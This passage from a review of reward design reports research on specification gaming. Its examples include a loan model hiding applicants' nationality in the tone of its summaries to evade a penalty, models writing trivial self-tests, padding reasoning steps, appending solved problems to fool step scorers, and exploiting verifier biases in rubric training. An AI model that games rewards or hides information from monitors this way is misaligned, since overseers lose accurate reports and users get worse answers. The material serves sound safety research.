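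The error rates come from recordings that the researchers collected beforehand. An agent that learned to seek out views the vision model misjudges could cause errors much more often than in those recordings, so this method protects better against accidental mistakes than against gaming.

### Following rules and resisting gaming

An agent that delivers every supply in the wrong order is gaming its specification in a broad sense. Qian and colleagues show that a more expressive reward can prevent this kind of failure when the designer knows the rule and can put it into words. They didn't check whether agents exploited the added rewards.

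One of GPT-4o's flat rewards for iTHOR has a clear loophole. At the start of an episode, it gives 5 points every time the agent tries to pick something up or put something down, even if the attempt fails. An agent that kept trying in an empty corner could earn 500 points in 100 steps, while delivering all four items earns 40.

Hierarchical rewards can have loopholes too. One that GPT-4o wrote for the same task gives the agent 8 points each time it pursues a different type of item from the one it placed last. Picking up and placing an item takes at most about 60 steps, for which the agent loses about 6 points. If it could take items back out of the sink, it could keep swapping them forever and gain at least about 2 points per swap. The added rewards aren't guaranteed to cancel out over such a cycle because they aren't based on a potential function.

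The study also kept the outcome reward throughout and used it to discard agents that didn't finish the task, so it supports adding subtask rewards to an outcome reward but provides no evidence for replacing the outcome reward with them. This filter works because the simulations can reliably check whether an agent has delivered everything. If the outcome reward had a loophole, agents that exploited it would pass the filter.

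Finally, the researchers supplied the rules to GPT-4o and scored the agents on those same rules. The human raters also judged the agents against them. Nobody asked an expert how to do the task, so the study couldn't reveal anything an expert would have forgotten to mention. It tests the step from a plan to a reward function, but not the plan itself.

### Subtasks from a language model

In *RDA*, the system that turns a list of subtasks into a weighted sum of rewards, a language model also writes the list. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, gave GPT-5 an instruction and the simulation's code. After each round of training, GPT-5 watched recordings of the agents, scored each subtask, and revised both the list and the reward function. The researchers compared RDA with Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model revises a reward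 function using only numbers from training.

In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while maintaining contact. Eureka's agent threw the package to the target. *RDA*'s first agent also got it there every time, but leaned on it with its torso. GPT-5 detected this in the recordings and revised the subtask to require both hands on the package. It then multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scored 0.9 and the right hand 0.1, the robot would keep only 10% of that reward.

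After five rounds, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for a human-written reward. Multiplying the rewards stops the robot from making up for poor contact by pushing faster, which it could do when the rewards were added.

Across four humanoid tasks, *RDA* averaged 0.70 for following instructions and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka succeeded slightly more often. This is direct evidence of less specification gaming, since throwing the package satisfies the success condition but not the instruction. However, the subtasks seem to have contributed little to the improvement. Lee and colleagues added *RDA*'s features to Eureka one at a time and tested the results on representative tasks:

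| System | Follows instruction | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also continues training from the best earlier agent | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also analyses recordings | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Also uses subtasks (full *RDA*) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Analysing the recordings raised the instruction score by 0.47, while adding subtasks raised it by only 0.02. The subtasks mainly helped the agent succeed, which Lee and colleagues attribute to clearer feedback about which part of the task had gone wrong. The final scoring was done by another model, GPT-4.1. Since *RDA* selects agents that one vision-language model rates highly, some of its advantage could come from qualities that such models tend to rate highly, and ratings from people would be a better test.

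The subtask rewards also interfered with each other. In a basketball task, the robot earned rewards for catching the ball, so it rarely tried throwing it at the basket. It stopped partway through the task, like the agent in Marklund and colleagues' stepping-stone example.

### Planning over an expert's map

In *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025) start from a simplified model of the task that an expert could provide. To reach a goal behind a locked door, for instance, an agent has to find a key, open the door and go through. The expert's model might represent the area as a grid, or only as rooms and the doors between them. A planning program finds the shortest route through this model and gives the agent the next step as a subgoal. If the agent strays from the route, the program plans a new one.

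The agent's extra reward is a potential equal to minus the remaining distance in the expert's model. If the goal is 12 squares away, the potential is −12, and moving one square closer raises it to −11. Agents with the grid model learned faster than agents using four other methods and succeeded on over 90% of mazes harder than the ones they had trained on. One of the other methods used the same potential but didn't tell the agent its next subgoal. It did about as well in a simple maze but struggled when the layout changed between episodes, so telling the agent its subgoals helped beyond the effect of the reward.

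The results depended on how detailed the model was. The room model worked well for the locked door but failed in a single-room maze, because the agent got almost no feedback before it reached the goal. A simple grid doesn't show which side of a locked door the agent is on, so the planner could choose a subgoal the agent couldn't reach. The researchers had to adjust the model to prevent this.

Jewett and Saisubramanian suggest that experts can also use the model to express preferences that the outcome reward leaves out. But the extra reward is based on a potential, so these preferences, like any mistakes in the model, can only affect the agent temporarily. If an expert marks the squares near a stool as squares to avoid, but walking past the stool is quicker, an agent that trains for long enough should still find the quicker route. The researchers built the models themselves and measured success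 and learning speed, so the experiments don't show what models real experts would provide or whether those models would affect gaming.

### A claim of 34% less gaming

*The Horcrux* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025) makes the most direct claim that decomposition reduces specification gaming. According to the abstract, breaking tasks into 12 to 25 steps reduced specification gaming by 34% across four kinds of failure. The title refers to embodied AI systems, such as robots, but the experiment involved no robot or other agent acting in an environment.

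Sahoo and Junkin built a small GPT-2-style language model with one module for planning, one for assigning subgoals and several for carrying them out. They trained it on 1,000 examples of people's preferences between chatbot replies and tested it on 50 more. They applied the label "specification gaming" when the average activity in a layer of the network and a detection score both exceeded thresholds they had chosen using validation data. They didn't check these labels against examples of a model exploiting a reward.

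The paper gives no table of gaming rates for the 34% figure, and each kind of failure had between 0 and 25 test examples. In a group of 25, a drop from 12 flagged examples to 8 would be a 33% reduction. The published settings list decompositions into 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts. If these are the steps in question, only one of the four settings falls within the supposedly best range.

The reported pattern doesn't favour decomposition in general either, since gaming was most frequent at 4 to 8 steps. Sahoo and Junkin acknowledge that the relationship is only a correlation and could reflect limits on the network's capacity. The 34% figure is too poorly supported to count as evidence that rewarding subgoals reduces specification gaming.

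## Is it safer to reward a language model's steps than its answers?

A language model usually writes out its working before it answers a maths problem. An outcome reward depends only on the answer, which a program can compare with the correct one. A process reward is a subgoal reward that scores each step of the working.

Rewarding a model's steps and rewarding its answer can give different results. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model calculated that he uses six a day, stated that there are two days in a day, and doubled six to get 12. An outcome reward would give full credit because the answer is right, even though the second step is nonsense.

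### Training a step scorer

A program can check a number, but it usually can't check whether a sentence of reasoning is sound. Researchers therefore train another language model to check the reasoning, using examples in which every step is labeled. This model, the step scorer, then acts as the verifier while the first model trains.

Uesato and colleagues had human annotators label the steps. Each annotator saw a problem, a correct solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step where the model made a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step stated something false, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. The marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect, and all earlier ones as correct. If an eight-step solution went wrong at step five, steps five to eight all counted as incorrect, even if their arithmetic was fine. The annotators produced 9,856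 step labels for 1,560 solutions.

Labels from people are expensive. The most widely used set has 800,000 labels but covers only 12,000 problems, according to Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) in *ScalePRM*. The researchers instead had a language model check each solution 16 times and labelled each step by majority vote. The majority vote matched their own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check, so a scorer trained on the majority-vote labels still learns from some that are wrong.

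*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the labels can also mean different things. Some record whether a step is correct, while others estimate how much it contributes to reaching the right final answer. A step that restates the question is correct but makes no progress. The sentence about two days in a day is incorrect, but it could get a high estimate if solutions that continue from it usually end with 12.

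### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on 1,319 school maths problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained one version on its own solutions, keeping only those with the right final answer. They trained another to imitate solutions written by people, which gave it an example of every step. Each version wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers took either the most common answer or the one that a scorer rated highest. For each of the main versions, they also had people check the working in 200 solutions that reached the right answer.

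The researchers then trained some versions further with a scorer. One version wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one the step scorer rated highest, and continued from there. The researchers trained it on the resulting solutions.

| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed working |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Final answers only | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
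| Human solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Scorer trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then rewards from a scorer trained on steps | Same scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human solutions, then rewards from a scorer trained on answers | Same scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |

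The versions in the first two rows got a similar share of answers wrong, but the one trained only on answers used flawed working for nearly a fifth of its right answers, a higher share than the other. The size of this gap is uncertain because the people checking the solutions often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both checkers found it, the rates are 7.9% for the version trained only on answers and 4.8% for the other. If one checker is enough, they are 31.7% and 18.0%.

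The second version learned by imitation, so those two rows don't test a process reward. The last two rows do, and there the scorer trained on steps had no advantage, since 3.8% and 3.4% differ by less than one solution in 200. The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 14.0% to 3.4%, but this compares the version in the last row with an earlier model from another group, so it doesn't measure what step-level feedback adds.

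The scorer trained on answers did so well because it had, in effect, learned to check steps. Its judgements matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They caution that this result may be specific to maths, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting higher satisfaction.

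An outcome reward is also a poor check on the working when the answer is easy to guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that compare two responses, write critiques of them, and say which is better. Random guessing gets this right half the time. When the models chose the right response, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were flawed. On maths problems, by contrast, right answers with invalid working were very rare. The critique figures may be too high, because Wang and colleagues counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from a human one, and a different criticism can still be valid.

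After further work on maths, OpenAI hoped in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* that rewarding steps would make models both more capable and better aligned than rewarding outcomes, if the results held in other domains. The argument for better alignment depends more on the model's incentives than on its accuracy.

### Removing the incentive to plan a trick

Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction and could raise its score by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rated each action separately, the assistant could still influence their preferences, but no action would be rewarded for its effect on later ratings. Training would therefore not favour the manipulation, even if nobody noticed it.

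This works only if later rewards don't count, and in ordinary reinforcement learning they do, even when every step is scored separately. For example, the drug-giving agent might earn nothing for adding a false allergy to the chart, but training would still favour the edit because it leads to the later reward for calling the prescriber.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change what counts. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two kinds of training favour the action with the highest value of:

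- *Ordinary training:* the reward for this step + the expected total of all later rewards
- *MONA:* the reward for this step + an overseer's approval

The overseer can be a person, another model or a written rule. It scores the action by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens afterwards. With MONA, the reward for editing the chart depends only on the overseer's assessment of that edit. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as it finds no good reason for the edit.

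Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using a diagram of what influences what. An agent has an incentive to control anything that its action can affect and that can affect a reward counted towards that action. In ordinary training, this includes every later state and reward, but with MONA it includes only the action's immediate result, its reward and the overseer's approval. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

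### The loan experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on invented applications for a $5,000 loan. They labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of the labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. A decision based on income and expenses would match the label 70% of the time, and one based on nationality would match it every time.

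The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first summarised the loan application, and a second model penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. Gemini then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only its own summary, earning 1 point if its decision matched the label and losing 1 if it didn't. It could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points without using nationality, and 1 point if it used it.

With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 with almost no penalty for mentioning nationality. It conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary said this gave her a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was listed as Welsh, but "very little disposable income" when the researchers changed only her nationality to English. Switching nationalities across the whole data set greatly reduced the model's score, which shows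 that its decisions depended on them.

With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made little difference. Both models received the same rewards, including the penalty on the summary. The only difference was that, in ordinary training, the reward for the decision also counted towards the summary.

Something other than the penalty may have led the ordinary model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They think it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an outcome reward can produce a hidden code than that a penalty on steps causes one.

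### When a model influences its own test

An outcome reward is especially easy to game if the model can influence how the outcome is measured. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received reward for writing valid and correct tests, but not for making them thorough. It also received reward for the share of tests its code passed, minus 0.002 points per character of code.

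After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was asked for a program to sort a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting saved eight characters, which gained it 0.016 points. The model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted. It earned less reward than the ordinary model but did better on the researchers' own tests, which neither model had seen. This wasn't a typical training run, because the researchers started both models with an instruction to program badly so that there would be something to improve.

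Rahman and colleagues saw a simpler version of the problem. They had a model answer each question 16 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. This worked at first, but after 150 rounds the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### What MONA costs

A model trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one with ordinary training, because it isn't trained to maximise the total. In the loan experiment, the designers wanted the model to give up the extra 0.6 points it could earn by using nationality. In other tasks, the model would lose some of the reward because the overseer failed to recognise good plans.

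How much the model loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the total reward the expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards. At each step, the agent picks the action that gives the expert the highest expected reward, even if the expert might not have chosen it. If the approval comes from someone who would do the rest of the task perfectly, the agent's policy is optimal.

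However, the agent has no reason to learn a plan whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, and saw how good it was only after the game. A program trained on experts' approval would probably never have learned it. For this reason, and because people could still detect most gaming by other means, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They saw more use for it where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

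MONA also can't prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming task, the model could look up the expected output of each test and write code that printed it. Designers can make the steps smaller, but each step must still be large enough for the overseer to judge its purpose.

The benefit disappears if the approval depends on what happens later. In a variation of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and rewarded the summary based on the copy's decision. The model again learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, because this influenced the copy's decision. An overseer who waits to see how a step turned out before rating it would restore the incentive that MONA removes.

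### How models game step scorers

MONA deals with plans that span several steps, but a process reward also introduces a step scorer that the model can game. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that current step scorers detect fluent writing more reliably than sound logic.

Rahman and colleagues used step scorers to train a model with 7 billion parameters on maths problems. Depending on how they turned the scorer's judgements into rewards, the model learned to game them in different ways:

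- *Appending a solved problem.* Asked how many minutes a woman's morning walk takes, the model gave 2.5 instead of 204. It then multiplied a matrix by a number, which nobody had asked for, and got that right. The scorer judged the added problem and gave full marks. Within 50 to 100 rounds of training, rewards reached their maximum, and accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.
- *Inflating the number of steps.* When part of the reward depended on the share of steps marked correct, the model split simple operations into many steps. It used 19 steps for one problem early in training and 39 later. Both solutions were right, but the later one took nine steps to convert two numbers that the earlier one had converted in two.
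- *Collapsing to one step.* Another reward divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, so each step in a ten-step solution could earn 0.1 and a single step could earn 1. The model put its entire solution into one step.

The reward that led to inflation was:

0.4 × (steps marked correct ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The verdict is 1 if the scorer accepts the solution as a whole and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model can't solve a problem and writes five steps, one of which is wrong. If the scorer catches the mistake and rejects the solution, the reward is 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. Splitting the four correct steps into 16 raises the reward to 0.4 × 16/17 = 0.38, although the reasoning is the same.

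This small gain can have a large effect because the training method compares each solution with others to the same problem. It takes 16 solutions, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If 15 of them earn 0.32 and the padded one earns 0.38, the padded solution is nearly four standard deviations above the average. The result would be the same if padding added only 0.001. On problems the model can't solve, padding may be the only difference in reward that training can use.

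The table compares ways to combine step scores, with 1 point for a step marked correct and 0 for a step marked incorrect.

| Solution | Average | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five steps, one wrong | 0.80 | 4 | 0 |
| The same, with the correct steps split into 16 | 0.94 | 16 | 0 |
| Five steps, all correct | 1.00 | 5 | 1 |
| The same, split into 20 steps | 1.00 | 20 | 1 |
| The wrong solution written as one step, which the scorer accepts | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

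Summing the step scores is the worst choice here, since a padded wrong solution earns more than three times as much as a concise correct one. The model can keep collecting reward without getting closer to the goal, as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle did by riding in circles. If the scores are averaged, padding raises the reward only when the scorer has marked at least one step incorrect. But scorers sometimes mark good steps incorrect, and a model that learns to pad its wrong solutions may also pad its correct ones.

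Wang and colleagues ran into similar problems with the models they trained to compare responses. They rewarded each model for making the same criticisms as a person. At first they measured what share of the person's points the model mentioned, and the model learned to write a huge number of critiques. They then also measured what share of the model's critiques matched the person's. Late in long training runs, the model began repeating identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward, for picking the better response, fell.

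A model could earn a reward by repeating a critique. Suppose a person makes two points and the model writes four critiques, one of which matches a point. The model has covered 1/2 of the person's points, and 1/4 of its critiques match. The score Wang and colleagues used, called F1, combines these shares as 2 × (1/2 × 1/4) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 0.33, which is below the 0.5 needed for a reward. If the model repeats the matching critique nine more times and the scorer counts every copy, 10/13 of its critiques match. The score rises to 0.61, which earns the reward even though the model has added no new critique.

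### Repairs and what they leave open

*Format constraints* block particular tricks. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a solution only if it contained exactly one final answer and nothing after it, which stopped the model from appending solved problems. Wang and colleagues told their scorer to check for repeated arguments first. These rules are easy to add, but someone has to discover the trick before writing the rule. For example, the reward that led to padding already included the rule about final answers. A model might also pass the repetition check by rewording the same point.

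With that format rule, a model that Rahman and colleagues rewarded only on the scorer's final verdict averaged 47.4% on six sets of maths problems, against 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching the correct answers. The scorer still judged every step in writing before giving its verdict, but the model couldn't increase its reward by adding steps. Judging steps therefore seems useful even when each step isn't rewarded separately.

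*Taking the minimum* scores a solution by its worst step. *Stop Summation*, the 2025 paper that introduced the PURE method, proposes this instead of adding up the step scores. In the table above, the minimum is the only one of the three measures that never rewards padding. But it gives full marks to a wrong solution written as one step if the scorer accepts that step. A model can also avoid mistakes by writing almost nothing, and Tiwari and colleagues found that a scorer used this way encouraged nearly empty answers.

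Using the lowest step score as the reward also penalizes correct solutions when the scorer makes a mistake. Suppose a scorer wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, with independent errors. A correct solution then has about a 10% chance of earning nothing if it has ten steps, and about a 33% chance if it has 40. A model trained on this reward would learn to show fewer steps, which would make its reasoning harder for people to check.

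*Rewarding steps only if the outcome is right* prevents the model from making up for a wrong answer with good-looking steps. Wang and colleagues gave 0 for choosing the wrong response and 1 + λ × (process reward) for choosing the right one, where λ sets the weight of the process reward. This helped slightly. Across seven benchmarks, models trained with this condition averaged 63.4%, and those trained without it averaged 62.8%. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its seven listed scores average 63.4%.) With no process reward, the average was 61.6%.

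The condition doesn't stop a model from trading accuracy for a higher process score. Suppose λ is 1. A model that is right 70% of the time and earns the process reward in half of those cases averages 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. A model that is right only 60% of the time but has learned to earn the process reward whenever it is right, perhaps by repeating itself, averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If λ is 0.2, the more accurate model averages more, 0.77 to 0.72. The process reward therefore has to be small compared with the outcome reward, unless the designer trusts the scorer.

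Rahman and colleagues tried a related rule that rewarded only the correct steps of accepted solutions and penalised only the incorrect steps of rejected ones. With this rule, the model scored 44.0% on three sets of problems, compared with 41.1% when only the verdict was rewarded. But without a penalty for extra steps, the model padded its solutions until the scorer missed most of the mistakes. The rule does not penalise a mistake in a rejected solution if the scorer misses it.

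Making step rewards depend on the outcome also conflicts with MONA. In the loan experiment, suppose the summary earns 1 point for avoiding nationality, but only if the final decision matches the label. An honest summary would earn 0.7 points on average, and one that conveys nationality through its tone could earn 1. The condition protects against a bad step scorer but relies more on the outcome reward. MONA relies more on the overseer to protect against a bad outcome reward, so a designer has to decide whether the overseer or the outcome reward is easier to exploit.

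*Potential-based shaping* would prevent padding in another way. If the scorer estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, the designer can reward the change in this estimate at each step. If the estimate starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.8, the steps earn 0.5 in total, however many there are. The model could still gain by writing a bad solution that the scorer rates as likely to succeed, unless the designer sets the final estimate to the same value for every solution, as the theorem requires. The step rewards can then guide the model, but they don't affect which policy is optimal. The solution with two days in a day would earn as much as a sound one, which is the problem that process rewards were supposed to solve.

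According to Liu and colleagues, step scorers often work better than outcome scorers for choosing among solutions a model has already written. Their advantage is less clear in training, where outcome rewards sometimes do better because models game the step scorer so severely. A scorer used only to pick the best of 96 solutions can pick a bad one that happens to look good, but using it as the reward gives the model thousands of chances to learn which flaws it misses.

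## What happens when a list of criteria becomes the reward?

Medical advice has no single correct answer for a program to check, so developers can train a language model on a rubric instead. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, each of which a verifier marks as met or unmet. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) contrast rubrics, which can contain criteria for one particular question, with fixed principles that apply to every prompt, such as "be honest".

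### From criteria to a score

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. An invented rubric might be:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Tells the user not to take ibuprofen without asking a doctor or pharmacist | 5 |
| Explains that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding | 3 |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 2 |
| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen | −4 |

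*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual formula. An answer earns the weight of every desirable criterion it meets and every undesirable one it avoids. The program adds these up and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. Here that sum is 14. An answer that does everything right scores 14/14 = 1. One that leaves out only the warning scores 9/14 = 0.64. One that gives the warning, the explanation and the alternative but also recommends a dose of ibuprofen scores 10/14 = 0.71.

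Neither of the last two answers is safe, but both earn most of the reward because it is a sum.

### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health. Each conversation has its own rubric, with positive points for things like advising the user to see a professional and negative points for faults like listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal.

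Experts are expensive, so researchers mostly use HealthBench for testing and train on criteria that language models write. RubricHub is a widely used collection of such criteria. According to *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026), language models produce its criteria and weights in several stages, including drafting criteria from general principles, combining several models' drafts and making the criteria harder. The medical part has 12,519 training prompts, with about 26 criteria each.

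### When the verifier gives credit by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues used RubricHub to separate two ways this kind of training can go wrong. In *verifier failure*, the verifier credits an answer for a criterion the answer doesn't meet. In the other, the verifier applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important.

To study verifier failure, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical prompts and another on science prompts. They did this once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies served as reference judges. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the majority of these judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed with the majority on 92% of the criteria in each domain.

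Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just started to credit. They then worked out what share of these, by weight, all three reference judges rejected:

| Training run | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, about two thirds of the model's newly earned reward came from the verifier's mistakes. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points, so using a larger model did not prevent the problem.

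On HealthBench, a separate check, the medical model trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450, while the scores the weak verifier gave it kept rising. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.32 and stayed there.

The researchers sorted 53,447 of these mistakes into three types of similar size. In the warfarin example, they might look like this:

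- *Partial credit for a compound criterion.* The criterion requires the answer to explain the bleeding risk and name two warning signs. The answer explains the risk but names no signs, and the verifier marks the criterion as met.
- *Treating something implied as stated.* The answer says that warfarin "interacts with many painkillers". The verifier credits it with telling the user not to take ibuprofen, although it never does.
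- *Imprecise matching.* The answer suggests aspirin, which also raises the risk of bleeding. The verifier accepts this as suggesting paracetamol, because both are common painkillers.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same. A better verifier therefore makes these mistakes less frequent without eliminating any type. Clearer criteria might also help, since two of the examples above depend on how strictly the verifier applies the wording.

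The reference judges can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers, they matched medical and science experts' marks about as well as experts typically match each other's. The researchers counted a mistake only when all three judges rejected the criterion, so the figures for mistakes are probably too low.

### Planting a bias in the verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues could only find the verifier's mistakes afterwards. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias instead. In their test environment, CHERRL, one verifier scores each answer against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward whenever the answer has a particular feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a certain format, and praise for the answer itself. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with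 each bias separately, on HealthBench prompts and on an instruction-following task.

The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the model produced the feature too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. The table shows when gaming began. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps.

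| Planted bias | Task | Gaming began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Phrases of blessing | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Certain format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

An odds ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in good and poor answers. If 20% of good answers and 32% of poor ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be (20/80) ÷ (32/68) = 0.53. The model was slowest to exploit features that were more common in poor answers, possibly because training reinforces everything about a good answer, including features unrelated to its quality. A designer who checked for gaming at step 300 would have missed half of these cases.

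Training on HealthBench prompts without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the planted bias towards self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. The two runs were otherwise the same, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of different verifiers. But the planted bonus was large, and an ordinary verifier has many smaller biases that can overlap.

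### When the verifier is right and the answers still get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the three reference judges to compare the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

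A more accurate verifier can't fix this, because even frontier models applying the rubric preferred the trained model. The judges' ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
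| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The model learned to mention more of what the rubrics listed. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and its answers became less accurate.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was on criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

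During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for faults to avoid. The biggest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can meet many of these by adding a line about seeing a doctor, whatever the question.

HealthBench's physicians put more weight on faults, at 22.5%, but inclusion criteria still made up 76.1%. On HealthBench prompts, the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The model had trained on RubricHub's criteria in both cases, so this doesn't show that expert rubrics cause less gaming. To test that, researchers would have to train identical models on physician-written and machine-written criteria for the same prompts.

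The evidence linking inclusion criteria to worse answers is correlational, because the researchers didn't change the weights to see whether the answers improved. When they compared a model's answers to the same prompt at different points in training, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of inclusion criteria met (−0.01). Longer answers probably contained more false claims simply because they made more claims.

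The 78.4% figure also depends on the judges' instructions, which told them to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. When Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions to evaluate a model of their own, it beat the original model 14% of the time, compared with 65% under different instructions. The reversal Mahmoud and colleagues found is large, but nobody has shown that patients or doctors would prefer the original answers by the same margin.

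### Is the list at fault, or the sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers another explanation, that the trouble comes from adding up the criteria. It trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and measured *coverage*, the model's ordinary HealthBench score, and *appropriateness*, its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

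Training with a weighted sum of the criteria as the reward raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

The researchers could see this incentive before any training. They edited 300 of the original model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size of change as a harmless paraphrase caused. A model could therefore increase its reward by dropping the key advice and naming one more condition.

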